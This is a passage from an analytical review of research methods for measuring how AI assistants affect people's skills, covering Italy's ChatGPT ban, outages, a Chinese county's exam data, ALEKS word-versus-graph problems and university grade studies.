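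They measured skill by the number of programming languages that a person used for the first time. This number fell by 8.4% during the ban, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 1%. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT can write working code in a language its user can't read. The fall could mean that people learned less without ChatGPT, or that they stopped publishing code they had not understood.

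Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT also could not show much about whether assistants erode skill over time. The ban began only four months after ChatGPT's release, which left little time for skills to fade, and four weeks is little time to regain them. A useful test would have compared how Italian and French programmers did on the same supervised problems, without AI, before and after a much longer ban.

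#### How many people really lost access?

Italians could get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs jumped within days of the ban, and that use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also jumped. Bonabi and colleagues argue that this did not affect their results much, because the first week alone gave similar estimates and few people would have turned to VPNs so soon. But the early jump in searches means that VPN use may have affected the first-week estimates too.

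As with the office licences, the average effect has to be divided by the share of people whose access changed. Suppose a third of Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT and half of those got round the ban. A sixth of all programmers would then have lost access, and an average fall of 6.4% would mean that each of them produced 38% less. That is a large drop to result from losing a four-month-old tool, particularly as GitHub's own AI coding assistant, Copilot, remained available. Either many more people depended on ChatGPT than this example assumes, or something else contributed to the fall.

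#### Thousands of programmers but only three countries

The 6.4% estimate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, which may understate the uncertainty because it treats each programmer as a separate source of information about the ban. A strike, a university exam period or good weather can affect output across Italy, introducing the same error into the data for tens of thousands of Italians.

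If output in each country shifts by about 3% from one period to the next for local reasons, the difference between Italy and the average of two other countries would vary by √(3² + 3²/2) = 3.7 points even without a ban. Combining this with the reported error of 2.1 points gives √(2.1² + 3.7²) = 4.2 points, and the 95% interval widens from between −10.5% and −2.3% to between about −15% and +2%. Adding more programmers would reduce only the reported error, not the variation between countries.

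Researchers can judge the uncertainty better by pretending that each of the other countries had the ban and measuring the "effect" in each. The chance that Italy's fall would be the largest by luck is about 1 in 21 if there are 21 countries, but 1 in 3 if there are only three. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a similar test with dates, pretending the ban had started a week earlier or in the week before Easter 2022, and did not find the same pattern. This makes a seasonal explanation less likely but can't rule out a one-off event in April 2023.

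#### Losing an assistant is not the reverse of never having had one

People who lose an assistant have already arranged their work around it. Suppose a programmer finished 100 tasks a month before ChatGPT, 106 with it and 96 in the month after losing it. A researcher studying the ban would estimate that access adds 10 tasks a month, although gaining it had added only 6.

The remaining 4 tasks matter most for detecting harm, because they could reflect a loss of unaided skill. They could also just reflect the time it takes to find new ways of working or set up a VPN. That disruption should pass within weeks, while lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild. A researcher can only detect the 4 tasks with output from before ChatGPT's release as well as from just before the ban. GitHub's public records go back to 2011, so they can provide the earlier baseline.

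### Countries where ChatGPT is blocked

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries, which makes them possible comparison groups for places where people use assistants. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, with its Russian-language version and a similar Chinese site. They also compared it with two mathematics forums, on the grounds that early versions of ChatGPT were poor at advanced mathematics.

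After ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to the other four sites (95% confidence interval about 5% to 25%). The gap had widened to about 25% by the end of April 2023. Readers' votes on new posts stayed much the same, so the decline does not seem to have been limited to weaker questions. Such a decline could affect people who never use an assistant, because they too rely on answers others have posted.

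By contrast, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports no fall in posts asking for information on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, and rules out any decline greater than 3.4%. Other events can easily hide an effect of this size. In the paper's later data, the gap between one group of forums and its comparison group jumped by about 40% in the summer of 2023, while many communities were restricting posts to protest Reddit's prices for access to its data.

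Countries without legal access to assistants work as a comparison only if people there use them less, but scientists in those countries appear to have used ChatGPT more. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished and applied it to preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication. They estimated that by August 2023 scientists had used ChatGPT on about 12.6% of preprints across all countries, with a higher rate where it was not legally available. More than 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, where the gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public.

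Many of these authors probably wanted help with English, but Bao and colleagues still found more use in the blocked countries when they compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. False alarms are unlikely to explain the result. The program misclassified some older abstracts as AI-assisted, but at similar rates in both groups of countries, and in one of the two preprint collections the error rate was slightly higher where ChatGPT was legal.

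A comparison between countries will underestimate the effect of assistants if people in the blocked country use them somewhat less, and will get its direction wrong if they use them more. Suppose using ChatGPT lowers a scientist's test score by 4 points, and 10% of scientists use it where it is legal and 18% where it is blocked. Average scores fall by 0.4 points in the first country and 0.72 in the second, so legal access appears to have raised scores by 0.32 points.

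Russian and Chinese programmers may have behaved differently from scientists. Activity on Stack Overflow fell relative to activity on Russian and Chinese programming sites, which suggests that programmers there relied on ChatGPT less at first. The early months after ChatGPT's release were probably the best time for such a comparison. China now has widely used assistants of its own, so a study today could not sensibly treat its population as unexposed.

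### When ChatGPT goes down

Service outages remove access for everyone at once, at times that users can't predict. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with recent news. There were eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, according to *Generative AI and the stock market*, a university newsletter item from SUFE. SMU, the Singapore university where the researchers were based, puts the fall at roughly 10% of average trading volume.

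*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT also makes investors think alike by comparing trading during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Trading by small investors fell by 5.6%, and share prices moved together less. The strongest shared pattern across the market explained 11% of price movements during outages, compared with 17% at other times. Three indirect measures of disagreement among investors also rose.

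This is suggestive evidence that an assistant can make a population's decisions more uniform, but the study had no data on what people asked ChatGPT or which investors used it. When fewer people trade, prices can also look less synchronised over five-minute intervals because they update less often. All three measures of disagreement are based on how much people trade, so it is puzzling that they rose when small investors were trading less.

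Both studies found that prices fluctuated less during outages, but they explain it differently. Cheng and colleagues think there was less informed trading, and find that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. The other study's explanation is that investors were no longer overreacting together. The first explanation implies that AI access is a benefit and the second that it is a harm, so the drop in volatility alone can't show which it is.

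Outages are useful for studying how people use an assistant from hour to hour. Researchers can learn almost nothing from them about lasting effects on skill or belief, because an outage doesn't undo what people have learned or forgotten, and the AI-written text they have read remains online.

### School programmes that begin in stages

A national school programme, such as Estonia's AI Leap, could last long enough to affect learning. Under the plan announced in early 2025, pupils in grades 10 and 11 would get access to AI tools from that September, and vocational schools would follow a year later. Researchers could in principle compare how results changed in the two kinds of school during the first year.

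That order of introduction would allow only a weak evaluation. Vocational schools teach different subjects to different pupils, whose results may already have been following a different trend, and the comparison would last only a year. Pupils in both kinds of school could also use ChatGPT on their own, so the study would measure the effect of official access and any teacher training that came with it, rather than the effect of having an assistant at all. If the programme taught pupils to use AI more carefully, it could improve their results even if unsupervised use was harming them.

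A government that wanted to know the effect would stagger the start among similar schools. It would not let the keenest schools go first, since their results may be improving anyway, and it would give pupils in every school the same supervised test before any school started. It would also have to ask pupils in all the schools how much they used assistants, because a programme that barely changes use can't reveal much about the effects of assistants. No school would have to be denied access permanently.

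### What all regions share

Even a perfect staged programme would miss one kind of effect. Regions read the same web, use the same software and pick up many of the same habits. If assistants change any of these, people are affected wherever they live, including in places where few people use an assistant. The change in a region's average score can be written as:

change in a region = c + b × (rise in use in that region) + g × (rise in use across all regions)

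Here c is everything unrelated to AI that changed equally everywhere. The term b is the effect of use within the region, both direct and through spillovers between neighbours. The term g is the effect of what all the regions share, such as AI-written text on the web. Subtracting the change in a late region from the change in an early one removes c, as intended, but it also removes g, leaving only b multiplied by the difference in use.

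Suppose two equally large regions make up the whole population, and use rises from zero to 80% in one and 20% in the other, an average of 50%. Let b be −0.5 points on a reasoning test and g be −10 points, and assume nothing else changes.

| | Early region | Late region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in use | 80% | 20% | 60 percentage points |
| Effect of use within the region | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
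| Effect of what all regions share | −5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Total change | −5.4 | −5.1 | −0.3 |

The regional estimate is a loss of 0.3 points, which most studies could not distinguish from zero, but the population has lost 5.25 points. Adding more regions would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the overall effect. If g were +10, the same comparison would miss a large benefit.

The size of g for real assistants is unknown and may be small, but none of the regional studies can detect it. In the Fox News study, the vote shifted by 3.5 points across the whole sample between 1996 and 2000, far more than the difference between towns with and without Fox News. If Fox News had changed how other channels covered politics, it would have caused part of that shift, and DellaVigna and Kaplan's comparison could not have detected it. In the petition study, Australians and Americans read much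 of the same English-language web, so changes to it could have affected both groups.

Choosing regions that share less would help, but such regions are usually less alike. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran one check on Italian and foreign programmers working on the same projects. This made the two groups more alike, but when an Italian slowed down, a French collaborator might also have slowed down, or taken over the work. Countries with different languages have less contact, so if AI-written text spread through one language's web years before another's, comparing the countries could recover part of g. But their schools, politics and media would also differ more, which makes it harder to believe that their scores would otherwise have changed in parallel.

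## People who started using AI at different times

People start using an assistant at different times, even when a company releases it to everyone on the same day. Researchers can treat each person's start date like an office's rollout date and apply difference-in-differences to individuals, comparing people who have started with people who have not. Like any comparison between users and non-users, the method misses spillovers that affect both groups equally.

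The main weakness of comparing people who started at different times is that they choose when to start, often for reasons connected to the outcome. Suppose a student who usually scores 100 drops to 90 one month and starts using an assistant to catch up. If she would have recovered anyway, her return to 100 will look like a 10-point benefit from the assistant. Another student starts when his parents leave to work in a distant city and nobody at home can help him. If he loses 10 points because they have gone, the assistant will appear to have caused the loss. Checking earlier results would reveal the first student's dip but not the second student's problem, because his results were normal until the month he started.

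### Homework and exams in one Chinese county

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) applied this design to 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled in one county in central China. In late June 2025, the local education bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. Reported use had risen from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80%, speeding up in September 2024 and again in January 2025. The bureau also supplied up to 30 months of exam results, as well as homework scores and completion times from a digital platform.

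Strömberg and colleagues grouped students by the month they started using AI. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare each group's change in scores since the month before it started with the change over the same period among students who never started. They express scores as a percentage of the average among students not yet using AI.

| | Average effect on users so far | Effect once fully developed |
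|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +11% | +18% after 6 to 10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes after 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −13% | −20% after 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −7% | −24% after two years or more |
| College entrance exam | −7% | −18% after two years or more |

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores (1.4 standard deviations) built up over about six months and then levelled off. Losses on the entrance exams took longer to appear, which makes sense because those exams cover several years of work. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the material.

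Many students seem to have let AI do their homework. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. They got high marks for homework and low marks in exams. Students who said they used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5% on monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

### Selection, sudden shocks and spillovers

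Students who took up AI were very similar to those who never did. Their monthly exam scores before starting were only about 0.2% higher and followed the same trend. Boys, students from better-off families and those with parents in knowledge-intensive jobs were slightly more likely to start. These similarities are good evidence against the idea that weaker or less motivated students were more likely to use AI.

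Strömberg and colleagues also ran the analysis with students who had not yet started using AI added to the comparison group, and report the same result. But the estimates and standard errors for exams, homework scores and homework time are identical to two decimal places. Adding thousands of students to the comparison group should change at least some of these figures, so this check may not have run as intended.

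Sudden personal troubles, such as illness or family problems, can't be the main explanation for the losses. Only five students who weren't using AI saw their average fall by more than 20% over six months. If personal troubles often caused falls that large, more of them should have shown up in 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI. Smaller troubles could still account for part of the effect.

Spillovers could have distorted the comparison if, for example, teachers had made exams easier as their classes got worse. But on county-wide exams, where students at different schools answered the same questions, the loss was about 23%, about the same as on exams teachers wrote for their own schools. Strömberg and colleagues also tested whether non-users did worse in classes where more students used AI. Their most precise estimate is that going from a class where no one used AI to one where everyone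 else did would change a non-user's score by between −1.0% and +0.9%. Large spillovers within classes therefore look unlikely. This test would not detect an effect on every class in the county at once.

### Can the start dates be right?

Students had to remember when they started, sometimes more than two years later. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with each tool, but the researchers couldn't see whether they did. Scores did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if many students had given dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the effect seem to build more slowly than it did, without changing its eventual size.

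Some students might also have hidden their AI use, since the survey came from the education bureau through their teachers. If 2% of users had said they never used AI, there would be about 430 hidden users among the roughly 5,400 students classed as non-users. If even a quarter of those hidden users had lost more than 20% on their exams, there would be about 100 such falls in the non-user group, rather than the five observed. Either almost everyone told the truth or those who hid their use were very light users. Such honesty would be unusual, given how many online workers denied using AI on studies. Registration records from the AI companies would show which explanation is correct.

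The earliest reported start dates are harder to accept. One group reported starting in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbots the surveyed students used most were Doubao, DeepSeek, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and Qwen, none of which was open to the public yet. Some students may have misremembered, or counted older homework apps as generative AI.

Yet the estimated loss after five months of use was largest at the beginning, at about 25% in early 2023, and had shrunk to about 16% by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers may have adapted. That could explain why the loss shrank, but not why the much weaker tools of early 2023 did so much damage. If these students began using AI months later than they said, something else must have caused at least part of the early loss.

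This matters most for the entrance exams. The losses of 18% and 24% come from students who said they had started by June 2023. Few students in the county used AI then, Doubao had not launched, and using ChatGPT in China required getting around the block. These students were probably unusual, and their start dates are the least trustworthy in the study.

The entrance exams also don't allow a proper test of earlier trends, because students take each one only once. Strömberg and colleagues therefore had to use a monthly exam as the "before" score and an entrance exam as the "after" score. A simpler comparison is more convincing. Among students who took the college entrance exam in 2025, those who used AI and those who did not had scored within about 0.1% of each other on the high-school entrance exam in 2022. On the college exam, the AI users scored about 5% lower. This comparison doesn't depend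 on when students started using AI, but students who were going to fall behind for other reasons may have been more likely to take it up.

### Is the effect too large to believe?

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, calls the study careful and rigorous but the effect "extraordinarily large". A fall of 1.4 SD would take a student from the middle of the county to about the bottom 8%. For comparison, he cites a Nigerian study that found a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring. He suggests that some students may have turned to AI after their parents migrated for work, and that the parents' absence may have lowered their scores. But he accepts the study's evidence that students without AI almost never had such large falls, and thinks such shocks probably played a very minor role.

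The effect is so large partly because it is measured in standard deviations of students' average scores across seven to nine subjects. Averaging cancels out many of the differences between students, so the same loss is a larger share of the remaining spread. Even in mathematics alone, the fall in monthly exam scores was very large, at 22%, or 0.84 SD.

Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20% is close to the 17% loss that Bastani and colleagues found in an experiment on mathematics in Turkish schools. But percentages are a poor way to compare losses on different exams, because adding 30 easy marks that every student gets would raise the average and make the same loss a smaller percentage.

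The time saved on homework also looks too small to explain the loss. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5% or 6% of their total study time. For such a small cut to reduce exam scores by a fifth, students would have to learn far more from an hour of homework than from an hour of other study, or they would have to be using AI to avoid other work too. Strömberg and colleagues think both are likely. They cite research showing that practising with questions is an especially effective way to learn, and suggest that students who skip it may get less out of lessons.

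Another objection, from Google researcher Blake Richards, is that students who use AI do as well as or better than others once you control for how long they study. Riley (2026) replies in *The 50 Percent Problem* that controlling for study time removes the effect the study found. He is right because, as with effort in PISA, studying less may be part of how AI lowers scores.

Richards's point matters for what schools should do. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment scored about the same in exams as non-users who spent as long, so AI may do little damage when students still do the work. But the users who spent that long may have been more motivated or had stricter parents. The apparent benefit among users who studied even longer is based on very few students. Strömberg told Riley that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month.

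The study provides good evidence that AI use lowered exam results in this county, mainly by replacing homework. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the estimated loss of about 5% on the college entrance exam is more reliable than the larger losses estimated after two years.

### What the county's average should show

If assistants lowered scores by an average of 7% among the 80% of students who used them, and there were no spillovers, the county's average entrance exam score in 2025 should have been 7% × 0.80 = 5.6% lower.

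Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI use had lowered the county's average monthly exam score by 3.4% by June 2024 and 9.9% by June 2025. They calculated these figures by multiplying their estimated effects by the share of users, so the figures aren't independent evidence that the effects are real. Some accounts make the loss sound much larger. Riley, for example, writes that overall student performance fell by 24% on monthly exams and 18% on entrance exams, but those figures are the estimated losses on the two entrance exams among students with at least two years of use.

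In the study, users' average entrance exam scores were 95.3 for high school and 95.9 for college, on a scale where 100 is the average for non-users. These scores only show how far users were behind non-users in 2025, not whether students as a whole did better or worse than in earlier years. If every student in the county had done 10% better than students did in 2022, the averages would be exactly the same.

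Neither the study nor its critics cite any published county or provincial result that shows the predicted fall. Outsiders can't easily look for one, because Strömberg and colleagues don't name the county. Even with the name, they would have trouble interpreting its results, because the questions change every year and a lower average could mean a harder exam. Everyone in the province takes the same exam, so comparing the county with the rest of the province would remove differences in difficulty. But it would also remove most of the effect of AI if students elsewhere had started using AI at the same rate.

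A fall of 5.6% would be large enough to detect on a test with a stable scale. In mathematics, it would be about 0.2 SD, somewhat more than the 14-point fall in average PISA reading scores in OECD countries between 2022 and 2025. The education bureau could give a sample of current students the 2022 entrance exam under supervision and compare their marks with those of students who took it that year. It would have to choose students at the same stage of school who had not practised on that paper.

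Later exams could also test a prediction from the study. By June 2027, everyone who was using AI in June 2025 will have had at least two years of exposure. If they all lost as much as the earliest users did, the county's average would be 14% to 19% lower than it would have been without AI (0.80 × 18% and 0.80 × 24%). A much smaller fall would suggest that students had adapted, or that the estimates for the earliest users were wrong.

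### Delayed changes in web browsing

Researchers can also use adoption dates to check whether an effect takes time to appear. Padilla and colleagues studied the web searches of 2,041 adopters in an American browsing panel in 2022 and 2023. They counted someone as an adopter after three consecutive weeks of chatbot visits. They compared adopters with people who had not yet adopted but later did, and left out those who never adopted. Before adopting, people made an average of 33 searches a week.

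| Weeks since adoption | Change in weekly searches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | +18.4 | +15.8 to +20.9 |
| 3 to 19 | −0.3 | −3.9 to +3.3 |
| 20 to 47 | −7.1 | −14.0 to −0.2 |

The initial jump in searches comes largely from the definition of adoption. People have to be at their computers to visit a chatbot three weeks in a row, and when they are, they also search more. Searches later fall by about 22%. Padilla and colleagues think people spent the first few months learning which questions a chatbot could answer. If so, a study that ended after four months would have missed the fall entirely.

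They argue that a delayed fall is hard to explain by selection, because any other cause would have to coincide with adoption and then have no effect for about five months. But some causes might fit this pattern. For example, a student who starts using ChatGPT during a demanding course may search less once the course ends. The delay is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the second and third periods overlap. Estimates beyond about 35 weeks are particularly weak, since they rely on the few people who adopted early and on a few weeks near the end of 2023.

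The results for education websites are another reason for caution. Adopters' visits to online learning platforms fell by an estimated 124 page requests a week, although they had averaged only 56 before they started using AI. A fall that large is possible only if their visits would otherwise have more than doubled. It seems more likely that adopters and the comparison group were at different points in their studies, or that a few very heavy users distorted the result. Padilla and colleagues also assigned people random adoption dates and found no effect, but this can't show whether the real dates coincided with changes in people's lives.

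*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and a later version of the panel, with data from 2019 to 2024, but reached a different conclusion. It found that searches rose briefly after people adopted a chatbot, while the number of different websites they visited rose and stayed higher. Padilla and colleagues found fewer visits to smaller websites. The two studies cover different years and measure different things, so both could be right. But people may also start using a chatbot when they have more to do online, which would make it look as if the chatbot led them to explore more.

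Researchers can reduce this problem by predicting who will adopt AI assistants from what people did before the assistants existed. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, scored American households by how much of their 2021 browsing was on sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. Households with higher scores were more likely to take up ChatGPT, and a new job or a sick child in 2023 could not have affected a score from 2021. Using only the differences in adoption that these scores predicted, Blank and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold, while time on productive tasks online stayed the same. They interpret this as a benefit, because people seem to have finished their tasks faster and had more free time.

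The method still assumes that leisure browsing would have followed the same trend in households with high and low scores without ChatGPT, and even small differences in trend can greatly change the estimate. A score one standard deviation higher raised the share of households that had used ChatGPT by the end of 2024 by only 2.5 percentage points. An estimated 4.5-fold increase among adopters therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 4% in leisure browsing between households one standard deviation apart. If people who did a lot of research and homework online in 2021 had increased their leisure browsing by an extra 4% for another reason, such as the end of the pandemic, the method would produce the same result even if ChatGPT had no effect.

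## Tasks that AI can do compared with tasks it cannot

Comparing people by when they started using an assistant works only while some of them haven't started. Once everyone has, researchers can compare tasks instead of people. If assistants have changed what a population can do, results should have changed most since late 2022 on tasks that an assistant can do for people. This is difference-in-differences with types of task as the groups:

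estimated effect = (change on tasks AI can do) − (change on tasks AI cannot do)

The same population does both kinds of task in the same months, so the comparison doesn't need a separate group of non-users, who might be unusual. Subtracting the change in performance on tasks AI cannot do from the change on tasks it can do also removes anything that affects both equally, such as a weaker year group or the aftermath of a pandemic. The method relies on parallel trends, meaning that performance on both kinds of task would have changed by the same amount without AI.

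### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues applied this design to ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. A student can paste one of its word problems into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Its graph problems, however, require students to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. To get a chatbot's help with a graph, a student would have to upload a screenshot and then recreate the answer in ALEKS, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*.

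One of the researchers sorted 100 problems by hand, and a language model sorted the rest. The model's labels matched the researcher's on 86 of the 100 hand-sorted problems. Sorting mistakes blur the contrast between the two types, so they should make the estimated effect too small.

The main analysis used 3.2 million records of students working on a topic between mid-2015 and September 2025. The model was:

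average log time on a topic in a quarter = the topic's usual level + a level shared by all topics in that quarter + β × word problem × quarters since ChatGPT's release + noise

Here "word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, so β is the extra change each quarter in time spent on word problems compared with graph problems. Taking logarithms makes β a proportional change. For college students β was −0.0284, a relative fall of 2.8% a quarter, or about 27% over 11 quarters (1 − e^(−0.0284 × 11)).

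| | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems, after 11 quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Older students do more of their work alone and can use chatbots more freely, so AI use would produce this age pattern. But the Grade 5 result is too imprecise to rule out a fall almost as large as the one in middle school.

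The estimated size of the fall depends on how the trend is modelled. Before ChatGPT, college students had been getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. Assuming that trend would have continued raises the estimated fall from 26.9% to 35.8%. A curve fits the college data better than a straight line and implies a fall of 42%, nearly all of it in the last four or five quarters. Rismanchian and colleagues distrust the curve because it implies that students slowed down on word problems for about half a year after ChatGPT's release. But a late, steep fall would make sense if few students used AI for mathematics until its mathematical ability improved.

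Spending less time on a problem isn't harmful in itself, since a student who gets a clear explanation from an assistant may learn the method sooner. To find out whether students learned less, researchers need to test them without AI.

### Opposite results with and without supervision

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses. Students usually take it first at home, practise on the platform and then retake it, sometimes at a supervised test centre. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 12.2 million response times from this test. They measured what students had retained using one extra question in every 30, which ALEKS picks without regard to how the student is doing, because the other questions adapt to each student and would have distorted the comparison.

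| Word problems relative to graph problems, after 11 quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No change (−3.0% to +3.1%) | −11.6% (−16.3% to −6.5%) |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% (−44% to −2%) | +85% (about +10% to +210%) |

The last interval was calculated from the published estimate and its p-value. The supervised odds ratio was 0.75, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.98.

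If students used to answer 80% of word problems correctly, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that only to 75%, because the odds would go from 4:1 to 3:1. The interval runs from 69% to just under 80%. FutureEd describes a fall from about 80% to 60%, which would cut the odds by more than 60%.

Results rose without supervision and fell with it, whereas most rival explanations predict the same change in both settings. If colleges had admitted weaker students, schools had stopped teaching word problems or ALEKS had changed its questions, results should have fallen in both. AI use can explain both changes because students who rely on a chatbot can get answers from it when unsupervised, but know less when they have to work without it.

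But the rise in unsupervised results shows only that students were getting help during the test. Those results would have risen even if something other than AI had lowered students' skill. Weaker reading is a plausible cause, because word problems require more reading than graph problems do, and American eighth-graders' reading scores were falling before ChatGPT could have affected them. It would lower supervised results on word problems, while chatbots would hide the loss at home. If this explanation is right, the decline should have begun before late 2022. Rismanchian and colleagues found no such trend, but their retention data start only in mid-2020.

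The supervised estimate rests on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter, so a drift before ChatGPT would have been hard to detect. As a further check, the researchers shuffled the labels "word" and "graph" among the questions 1,000 times. An effect at least as large as the observed effect appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or in 2.7% when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty. The study also has no data on AI use, and its practice and placement data come from different students.

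Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. It isn't obvious which result the company would prefer, because evidence that students learn less from practising on its platform is unwelcome but could also help to sell supervised tests. Anonymised data are available on request, so an outside team could rerun the analysis.

On this evidence, students almost certainly used AI on unsupervised word problems. They probably also retained less, though the loss could range from trivial to serious.

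### University courses more and less open to AI

Three studies have compared university courses in a similar way, testing whether grades rose more where students could use AI for more of the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examines a large university in Texas. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) uses records from an Israeli university. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a large university in the American Midwest.

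| | Texas | Israel | Midwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a course open to AI | Share of required tasks that involve writing or coding | At least 40% of the grade from work at home or presentations, compared with 10% or less | Share of the grade from unsupervised work |
| Courses in the main analysis | 319 | About 5,700 | 1,391 |
| Effect on average grades | +0.12 on a 4-point scale | +0.6 to +1.3 on a 100-point scale | +0.01 to +0.07 on a 4-point scale |

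The Texas result can also be stated as a rise of 13 percentage points in the share of A grades, which sounds much larger. That figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding with a course that has none. These tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies a rise of about 3 points.

The Israeli estimates weaken under stricter tests. When Hausman and colleagues compared only similar courses, the effect in the second year after ChatGPT's release fell from about 1.5 points to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that a course could move between the two groups from one year to the next. If teachers changed how they assessed a course, that might have changed its grades.

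The Midwestern range reflects uncertainty about the pandemic, when grades in courses with more unsupervised work fell by 0.060 points relative to others. If a share λ of that gap remained after 2022, then:

effect of AI = 0.010 − λ × (−0.060)

If the pandemic had no lasting effect (λ = 0), the estimated effect is 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the pandemic's effect persisted in full (λ = 1), the estimate is about 0.07, which is statistically significant. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues cannot tell which value of λ is right, because courses were still returning to normal when ChatGPT appeared. They can rule out an effect above 0.109, which is less than half the step from a B− to a B.

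The data also contain no reliable sign that AI has made courses more or less satisfying for students. Students' ratings of how well they understood the subject did not change detectably. In courses more open to AI, interest seemed to rise and workload seemed to fall if the pandemic's effects were assumed to have vanished by 2023, but neither changed significantly if those effects were assumed to have persisted.

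### Why grades reveal little about skill

Since students can use AI on coursework, higher grades need not mean more learning. Chirikov examined this by comparing courses in which homework counted for different shares of the grade. Where it counted for more than the typical 30%, the share of A grades rose by an additional 16 percentage points in courses with writing and coding tasks. Where it counted for less, the additional rise was only 1.7 points and could easily have been chance. If students had become better writers and programmers, their exam results should have improved too, so the likelier explanation is that AI was doing some of the homework.

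An experiment in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) supports that reading. Students randomly given earlier access to an AI support system scored 2.56 points higher on homework but showed no detectable gain on the next exam. Neither result shows that students' skills had declined, because homework marks would also rise if AI had done the work and left skills unchanged.

Hausman and colleagues tested for lost skill more directly. They compared the second-year grades of students who took introductory courses open to AI before ChatGPT's release with those of students who took such courses afterward. Students with AI experience scored 0.9 points higher in later courses that were open to AI. In later courses that mostly used supervised assessment, they scored 0.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 0.2 higher. Hausman and colleagues suggest that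 early AI use may undermine unaided skill, but their estimate is also compatible with no loss.

Unchanged grades are no easier to interpret, because a teacher who always gives A grades to the top third of a class will keep doing so whether the class improves or declines. Teachers can also set harder assignments or move marks from homework to exams. At the Midwestern university, the typical student's share of marks from unsupervised work fell from nearly 100% at the height of the pandemic to about 60% by late 2022, and has mostly stayed between 50% and 63% since. Grades there still rank students much as they did before. SAT and ACT scores, from tests taken before college, now predict grades somewhat less well, but the decline has been no larger in courses open to AI.

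Changing how students take an exam can also produce a misleading result. In a Norwegian management course, failures rose sharply in 2025 when a supervised exam without notes replaced a take-home exam, according to *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Take-home grades had been broadly similar from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to 2024, so the rise does not necessarily mean that weak students had been relying on AI to pass. Losing their notes may have hurt these students as much as losing AI did.

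### What the subtraction can hide

Even a perfect task comparison measures only how much more scores changed on one kind of task than on the other. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of word and graph problems. The table shows how assistants might have changed average scores on each, in points.

| What assistants did | Word problems | Graph problems | Estimated effect | Change in whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
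| Replaced practice on word problems only | −4 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Also weakened study habits in general | −7 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Also explained all of mathematics better | −1 | +3 | −4 | +1 |
| Freed time that students spent on graph problems | −4 | +2 | −6 | −1 |

The estimate is −4 in the first three rows, although students did worse overall in two of them and better in the third. A general decline in study habits cancels out because it lowers both scores. In the last row, students move effort from one kind of task to the other, which produces the largest estimate and the smallest loss.

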